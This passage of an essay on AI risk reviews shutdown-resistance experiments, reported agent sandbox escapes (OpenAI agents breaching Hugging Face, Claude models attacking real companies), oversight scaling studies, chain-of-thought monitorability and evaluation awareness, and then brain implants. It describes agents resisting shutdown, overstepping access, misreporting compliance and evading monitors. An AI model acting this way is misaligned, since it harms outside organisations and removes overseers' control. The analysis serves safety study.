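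That result is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had told the models to accept shutdown, and the script would have stopped them from finishing their task. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

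An earlier round of trials had a similar pattern. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow shutdown and in 7 of 100 when it was, while Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time.

Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. When the team told three models that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained exactly how to allow it, the resistance disappeared. The models still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with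 DeepMind's.

This is good evidence that these models had no strong will to live, which should have appeared when they were told they were about to be erased. It doesn't count for much against instrumental convergence, though, because Omohundro's chess robot doesn't value its life either, only its chess. A model that disables a script to finish its sums is following the same logic, and a clear instruction works because the model gives it more weight than the sums. People can add such instructions only for the dangers they foresee.

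Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which resistance did no real harm, and that after clearer instructions, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. He is right that this doesn't tell us how a system would behave in a catastrophe. Palisade Research has since tested a second setting, described in its *Technical Report*, in which a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol. The model could see a person press a red button that would shut the dog down. It took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions made this rarer in the simulation but didn't end it.

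### Orders to stop and decisions about itself

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in more ordinary conditions. They took records of agents in the middle of programming work, inserted a request to stop, and gave each model a way to check that the request came from its real operator. In 63,000 trials with seven models, the average non-compliance rate ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the task set. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 0.0% on the same set.

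Some models kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine. Their explanations were that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One treated a warning that its budget was running out as a reason to work faster, although the warning included an instruction to stop at once.

When the researchers removed the means of checking, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Some of this looks like caution. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. An agent that obeys every stop request is easy to sabotage, so developers need one that can tell who sent the request.

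Results are worse when people leave the decision to the agent. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated human asked an agent to deal with a matter that affected the agent itself, such as handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own error. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes. The rate was 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

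Gemini 3.1 Pro had ignored only about 1% of the verified stop requests in Biyani and colleagues' command-line tests, so the same model can appear to comply or resist depending on what a test measures. Part of the difference is that Zhang and colleagues also count episodes in which an agent only argues against being shut down. But in 70% of the episodes they counted, the human didn't get the outcome they needed. In 43%, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the computer's log showed that it had never taken the step it had promised or claimed to take.

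Their results also complicate the idea that these systems act only to complete their task. When an agent faced a restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. This was the only change that reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced the cases in which they cited their work. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the agents meant what they said. A model trained on many stories about robots could be imitating them, but an agent with tools can do the same damage whether or not it is.

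*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes experiments from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which leading models defied direct instructions in order to protect other AI agents from deletion. Unfinished work is also a poor explanation for this result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first large breakout happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. It ran them in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents used flaws in that service to get out.

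Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months, according to the technical report OpenAI published afterwards. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, creating a message board, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time.

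On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package service, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents escaped through a different flaw the next day.

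They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with the test. They got in by combining login credentials left exposed online with weaknesses in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands inside its production systems, gained administrator-level access to parts of them and downloaded four private code collections. METR (2026), a research group that investigated the attack with OpenAI's cooperation, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

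Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, wrote the next day to express concern. On 19 July an alert flagged agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network, and a day later the two companies realised that they had found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI had taken about a week to learn of the breach, and Fortune (2026) judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

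OpenAI then stopped the tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 25 July it had halted all work with the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. It also paused some training for two weeks. The agents could have done much more damage. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data, and a change that agents proposed to Hugging Face's code never went into use. OpenAI doesn't describe the agents resisting the clean-up, although the extra accounts would have helped them keep their access.

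OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and some of its training took place while the message board was open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. A leak in a training sandbox can therefore do lasting harm, because an agent that does better by using it may learn to look for others.

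Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it to leave messages. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and Nolan (2026) writes that employees had known for weeks. The agents' use of the wiki shows that they cared about more than the answer to the next question. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes posts about saving information in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Protecting notes is a modest subgoal, but it is the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

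### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. In each case the task was to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. The models were told that they had no internet connection, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and they did have one.

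The models responded to this in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the public repository that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
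- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, realised that they were real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

Anthropic first called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described their situation as a simulation. After further study, it took a harsher view. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that the internet was real but interpreted it in whatever way let the task continue. When researchers reran the episode with clearer evidence, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but rarely checked whether it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added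 hints that it lacked permission.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed these incidents as they happened. The company found the first three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to 481 million and found nothing else as serious. It saw no sign that Claude had coordinated with other agents, hidden evidence or pursued a goal of its own.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. It was restrained only by its own judgement about which systems it was allowed to access.

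Meta and Google had similar incidents during their own tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

### The training run of 20 September

On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and closer monitoring. About a month later another agent escaped. It was working on a research question in an environment without internet access when it found a gap in the network controls that let it query a public chatbot. The escape was small, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that it was the first unauthorised access OpenAI had reported since the new measures, and concludes that they were insufficient.

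The monitoring worked this time, raising an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically, but it didn't, and the agent kept going for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives these timings. As far as anyone has reported, the agent played no part in the automatic shutdown's failure.

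OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It decided to abandon the model involved and start a new training run. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. By then it had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July. Agents had attacked government websites in the United States and Australia and leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

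The pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that work had restarted in an environment cut off from the internet. Before restarting, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape strengthened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated.

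### Was intelligence the reason?

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for premise 3. The agents found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and a less capable model would probably have stayed contained. When OpenAI repaired one flaw, the agents found another within a day. A more capable agent can find gaps that people have overlooked and, as Yampolskiy says, it needs only one to escape.

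Anthropic's incidents give premise 3 much less support. Claude could reach the internet without defeating a restraint because somebody had left it connected. Its ability made the attacks more damaging, but a far weaker program could have used the same connection. This fits LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes. OpenAI's sandbox was a more serious attempt at containment, but it also gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service, which is how they came into contact. We can't tell from these cases whether a much more intelligent system could get out of a computer with no connection to any other system. Companies do seem to find such isolation inconvenient, since OpenAI adopted it for its most advanced training only after two pauses.

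The red-teaming in October gives some reason for hope. A company that uses its best model to attack its own defences can fix the holes before a later model exploits them, which could lower the yearly risk in Yampolskiy's argument. But the company has to repeat this with every new model, and the attacking model has to search honestly. If the attacking model shared the goals of the model it was meant to help contain, it might leave a hole unreported.

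People ended each of OpenAI's breakouts once they understood what was happening. Premise 4 requires an AI system that humans can no longer stop, and none of these systems came close to that. But response speed matters, and OpenAI's improved a great deal between July and September. In July its agents were on the internet for eleven days before the alert that led to a full response, while in September the alarm came after 15 minutes. The two and a half hours that followed the September alarm could still be dangerous, because the agents at Hugging Face went from running code in one place to controlling several large parts of the system in under 13 hours, and a faster system would need less time.

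"Regained control" also overstates what happened at Anthropic. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each and ended long before anybody knew about them. People can find such cases afterwards only if the evidence survives, and these models hadn't tried to hide it. A model that successfully concealed an escape wouldn't appear in any of these reports, so we can't conclude from the known incidents that this never happens.

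### Assigned tasks and misaligned ones

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test by getting the answers. Some commentators took this as a reason not to call the models rogue. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that "that's how misalignment was always going to work". In the best-known thought experiment about misaligned AI, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible causes harm by using any available means to do so.

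This is right up to a point, because premise 2 also covers assigned tasks. An agent seeking an answer and one seeking freedom will behave alike while a barrier keeps them from their goals.

An agent absorbed in a task has no reason to resist being stopped once the task is over or its operator has clearly cancelled it, and it doesn't need to take over anything the task doesn't require. An agent that wanted freedom for its own sake would have a reason to wait, hide and try again. So far the evidence mostly fits the first description, and the most common dangerous quality is recklessness. The exceptions are the wiki pages and the agents that spoke of their own fate in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

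Task-driven agents could still do great harm if someone gave them a long and ambitious task. Running a company, unlike filling in a spreadsheet, is never finished, so an agent with that job would always have a reason to stay on. OpenAI had trouble with a model's persistence before it learned of the attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

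### Does misbehaviour rise with ability?

Anthropic's results suggest that greater ability does not always bring more escapes. When the company recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic suspects that changes to its training helped, and it found that more alignment training reduced the biased reading of evidence. Such behaviour seems to be very rare in ordinary use. Anthropic found violations in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored, and these too were attempts to complete the user's task.

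So ability alone doesn't determine how a model behaves, and training can push the other way. This seriously weakens the view that escape depends only on intelligence. But even a rate far below 30% would not be safe enough on its own. If each of 100 agents independently had a 3% chance of breaking out, the chance of at least one breakout would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. OpenAI was running thousands of agents in July. Developers therefore need a secure sandbox and a monitor that detects breakouts, as well as a low rate of misbehaviour.

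The comparison between the older and newer models is also weaker because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Suppose a newer model were as inclined to do harm as Mythos 5, but recognised 62.5% of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those. It would then do harm in 80% of the remaining 37.5%, or 30% of all runs, which is about the rate Anthropic measured. The score alone can't rule this out, although the models' own statements count against it.

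A model that suspects it is in a test may behave better, but it may also decide that nothing it does will count. In a 2025 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the samples where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. But Mythos 5 attacked real companies while insisting that they were simulated, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm in Anthropic's replica only after saying that it was simulated.

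Tests that are harder to recognise would help. Biyani and colleagues built some from recorded conversations between real developers and their coding agents, and outside judges found these much less recognisable as tests than the standard programming tasks. When the researchers inserted a request to stop, the models failed to comply 1.4% of the time. Four of the seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5, had no recorded failures.

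## How oversight weakens as the capability gap grows

A model that can tell a test from real work has a small advantage over the people who wrote the test. If premise 3 is true, advantages like this grow with the capability gap until no overseer can keep up. Nobody can test that premise on a superintelligence yet, but researchers can have weaker AI systems check stronger ones and measure how often the weaker systems succeed.

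### Elo ratings

Chess players measure differences in strength with a rating system named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player's chance of winning (counting a draw as half a win) is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Under the Elo formula, two equally rated players each win half the time. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins 1 game in 11, and with a gap of 800, 1 in 101. Each further 400 points makes the odds ten times worse. The weaker player's chance never reaches zero, so under this formula a wide gap could make escape nearly certain but not logically necessary.

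The gap in the formula is in skill at one contest, which can differ a lot from the gap in general intelligence. A brilliant physicist has no advantage over a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because both can always force a draw. Oversight is also less symmetrical than chess, because the overseer and the system do different jobs, and one may be much easier than the other.

### Guards and Houdinis

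*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how skill at oversight depends on general ability. It took the general ratings of 14 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The models then played games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the Guard, and each model got a separate rating for each role.

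- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one. The judge is the Guard.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer tries to spot a harmful function that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company, and a third model narrates what happens.

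| Game | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 | Side that gains more from extra ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Overseen system |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

These figures allow the overseers to work through intermediate models where that helps, and success generally falls further as the gap widens.

Debate looks much better than the other three games mostly because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while random players almost never win the others. At a gap of 400, the judge does only 1.7 percentage points better than a coin flip.

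One strength of debate is that the debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability rose, because a more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent. The judges improved as their own ability rose. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges hadn't read. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI judges got 76%, compared with 48%. But the debaters' main advantage in that study was having read the story, and the judges could see which quotations from it were genuine. Engels and colleagues also warn that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

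The other three results are close to the 9% that the plain Elo formula gives, but for different reasons. In Wargames, the Houdini's rating hardly changed with its general ability, so the monitors seem to have lost because they were weak and the game favoured escape. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better only because they produced more working backdoors, which were no better hidden than those from weaker models.

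In three of the four games, extra intelligence helped the overseer more than the system it oversaw, so oversight in those games gets easier if both improve by the same amount. That is encouraging for oversight by AI, but it doesn't help human overseers, whose abilities stay the same.

The percentages are less reliable. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the results for a gap of 400 come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The models were also instructed to play villains, and all of them are now old. Nobody knows how many points would separate a superintelligence from a person, or whether the lines stay straight that far.

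### Checking and doing

Engels and colleagues expect the lines to flatten eventually, because in some tasks a player can become so good that further intelligence adds nothing. An overseer who reaches that point stops falling further behind. This is most likely where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works.

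Computer-checked proofs are the best example. A mathematician or an AI system writes every step of a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. An ordinary laptop can check a proof that took superhuman insight to write, and the kernel rejects an invalid step however capable or persuasive the author is. A very capable system could look for a bug in the kernel, which is a good reason to keep kernels small and to check important proofs with several independently written kernels.

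The advantage ends where people can't state precisely what they want, because the kernel can check the proof of a statement but not whether the statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but nobody knows how to write a similarly precise specification for "this economic plan is good for people".

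It is also hard to check that something is absent, such as a hidden flaw in a long program. Proof-carrying code can sometimes help, because the more capable party has to do the hard work of constructing the proof. For other tasks, the evidence arrives too late. A drug's side effects may take twenty years to appear, and a clever argument that there won't be any is much less reliable than waiting to see.

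If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that AI does far better on tasks with easily checked answers, the capability gap has so far grown fastest where people can most easily oversee AI.

### A chain of overseers

People who can't check a superintelligence directly might check a system slightly more capable than themselves, use that system to check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process works is the product of the chances for each check. With ten checks that are each 99% reliable, that chance is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). If each is 90% reliable, it is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

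Developers would also have to repeat the process as they build new systems. If a company went through the 99% chain once a year and any failure were final, its chance of still being in control after seven years would be below one half. As with Yampolskiy's constant yearly risk, the links have to become more reliable over time.

Adding links makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. Suppose a task favours the overseer so strongly that it performs as if it were rated 400 points higher than its general ability. It would then beat an equally intelligent system 91% of the time. Now suppose people want to control a system 800 points above their first trusted overseer:

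| Links | General gap at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four links work best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Without the overseer's advantage, a chain would do worse than a single step. Two links of 400 points would each succeed 9% of the time, and both would succeed less than 1% of the time, whereas checking the system in one step would succeed about 1% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best whenever neither role has an advantage at equal ability and both gain equally from intelligence.

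Putting several checkers at each link is a more promising way to strengthen a chain. If two checkers each miss 10% of failures and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%, which raises the chance that all ten links hold from 35% to 90%. But two copies of one model probably have the same blind spots, so the second would add very little.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that human institutions have a similar weakness. Courts, audits and elections can catch one another's mistakes because people roughly understand what they are judging. Rost argues that if AI becomes far more capable than humans, these checks will start to fail together, since they all depend on the same human ability to oversee. Even trusting an expert on her track record requires someone who can tell whether she was right.

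### Weak teachers and written reasoning

OpenAI tested an early version of one link in 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which made many mistakes, to see whether GPT-4 would learn the intended task or copy the errors. GPT-4 did better than its teacher, and with a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Results were much poorer when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment requires. The experiment also couldn't test the case that worries people most, a model that misleads its supervisor, because GPT-4 had no reason to do so.

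OpenAI dissolved the team behind this work in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Developers now rely heavily on a simpler method. Modern models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this catches misbehaviour better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

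The method works because a model that can solve a hard problem only by writing out the steps can't easily hide a complicated plan. The method becomes less effective if models learn to do more of their thinking without writing it down, or to control what they write.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to figures given by the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models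 leave content out in this way in ordinary use.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them overall. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that a strong sandbox makes escapes harder to hide as well as harder to carry out.

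In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied why some models are easier to monitor through their written reasoning than others. Better base language models reason better without writing, and some changes to their internal design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. Neither ability is a perfect measure of monitorability, but the researchers expect their models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as the models grow more intelligent.

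Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own logs and weaken monitoring, but they stated this openly in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

AISI had foreseen much of this. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to warn that the foundations of much current oversight would probably erode without intervention. Taylor's personal view was that oversight at that time was "pretty decent". Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December some of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than the institute had expected. They still consider monitoring useful, particularly for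 behaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Models that know about tests

In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that it can tell tests from ordinary work, where it may wonder just as often. Nor does it show whether wondering changes the model's behaviour, which is what matters.

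The evidence on whether AI models behave better when tested is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what people fear. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

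A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task in which it could cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, which is too little to generalise from, but an effect that large would make a safety test nearly useless for predicting how a model behaves outside the test.

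Anthropic has better tools for studying evaluation awareness than outsiders do, because its investigators can examine a model's internal activity as well as its text. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, they found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for hardly estimating whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism seems fair, since nobody can correct the test scores for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

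### Tools the overseen system can't corrupt

Premise 3 is therefore too simple. A wider gap makes oversight harder in many tasks, and under the Elo formula a modest disadvantage can quickly become a hopeless one. A person checking a long program for hidden flaws will probably miss more of them as the system that wrote it improves, but a sound proof checker remains reliable however capable the prover becomes. Whether oversight works depends on the task and on whether the overseers have tools that the more capable system can't fool or win over.

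Few of today's tools are as trustworthy as a proof checker. A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence, but the model being checked wrote it. An AI monitor can read far more than any person, but it helps only if it is honest and doesn't share the other system's blind spots. Tools that examine a model's internal activity are an attractive fallback because they don't depend on what the model writes, but researchers can't yet use them to read a whole plan.

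Good tools also weaken premise 5. Someone with a proof checker can safely accept a theorem she could never have proved, so she doesn't need to match the system that proved it, though she must understand the theorem well enough to know it is the one she wanted.

Some of the decline in monitoring is also a choice. Particular design changes improve a model's unwritten reasoning, and a developer could leave them out and accept a less capable model. Competition could deter companies from doing this while their rivals don't, even if the models aren't very intelligent.

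## Brain implants and the merger of people with AI

Musk thinks people can close part of the capability gap with AI by connecting their brains to it. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to build the connection, and its implants now let paralysed people control a computer by thought. But such a connection would help people keep up with AI only if a slow link between brain and computer is what holds them back, and the best evidence counts against that.

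### The case for merging

Musk explained his reasons in 2017, in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Someone using a phone sends information by "moving two thumbs very slowly", he said, and AI can't become closely integrated with a person who communicates at that speed. He argued that the AI will then act on its own, and that the more separate it is, "the more likely it is to turn on us". A much faster link would make the AI feel like part of the person. People say "I'm hungry" even though the hunger comes from one part of the brain, and someone whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it". Without a merger, Musk expected humans to end up useless or living like house cats, though he called the house cat's life a good outcome.

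Musk also thought power was safer when many people held it. If everybody had Superman's abilities, no single Superman could do much harm, so he wanted billions of people to have their own AI extension. When the interviewer objected that computers would still think far faster than people, Musk agreed that implants wouldn't solve every problem but called them "directionally correct".

Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* relied less on the speed of the link. It argued that two species which both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so the best hope is to become one team. Altman defined merging loosely, so that it could mean having electrodes in the brain or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. By that definition, many people have now merged with AI, but they haven't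 become noticeably better at checking what it does.

Altman added that the process "probably cannot be stopped". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) points out that writers on the merger tend to describe it both as a race and as inevitable. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since nobody needs to race towards something certain to happen.

Ray Kurzweil wants people to merge with AI more to expand their abilities than to protect themselves. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that people will become funnier and better at music. In September 2026 he joined the start-up Subsense as an adviser, and *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he described smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Some enthusiasts don't aim to protect humans at all. According to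 The Nation (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page imagined merged humans competing for resources with many other kinds of intelligence until "the best would win".

Dean Ball, who rejects the industry's silent consensus about a handover, also favours merging with AI. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

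### From electrodes to a moving cursor

Brain cells called neurons signal with electrical pulses, or *spikes*, that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close to a neuron picks up each spike as a tiny change in voltage. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes spread along 64 threads, each thinner than a hair. Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first recipient in January 2024. In *The Merge*, an article for LIFE magazine, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement.

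Arbaugh's motor cortex still becomes active when he tries to move his hand, and many neurons there fire faster for some directions than for others. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when he tries to move right and 10 times when he tries to move left. Software can then move the cursor slightly right for each extra firing and slightly left for each missing one. One neuron is too noisy to rely on, so the software combines many and gives more weight to the informative ones. It learns these weights in practice sessions in which the user tries to follow a target on the screen.

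Speech implants work similarly. Electrodes record from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and voice while the person tries to talk. Software estimates many times a second which sound the person is attempting, and a language model turns the likely sounds into likely words.

Engineers measure the results in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If each of 1,024 electrodes takes 20,000 readings a second, at 10 bits per reading, the implant collects about 205 million bits per second. The resulting cursor movements carry fewer than 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes between the signal a device records, the brain states software can recognise in that signal, and what the person chooses and confirms. Adding electrodes directly increases only the signal, whereas Musk's argument depends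 on people choosing and confirming more.

### What recipients can do

By November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than 30 recipients of its brain implant. That month the US Food and Drug Administration let it start a "pivotal" trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that it doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials of controlling a computer or robotic arm and of decoding words, and a planned trial of restoring sight. Arbaugh, a recipient, writes there that he found work through his implant.

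The usual speed test asks the user to click on highlighted squares in a grid. With about 1,000 squares, a correct click is worth about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can single out one square, and each wrong click cancels a correct one. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, which on such a grid means four correct clicks every five seconds. Its engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Most of the threads had slipped out of Arbaugh's brain tissue in the weeks after his surgery, but the company restored and then increased his speed by changing the software, which suggests that better decoding can matter more than extra electrodes.

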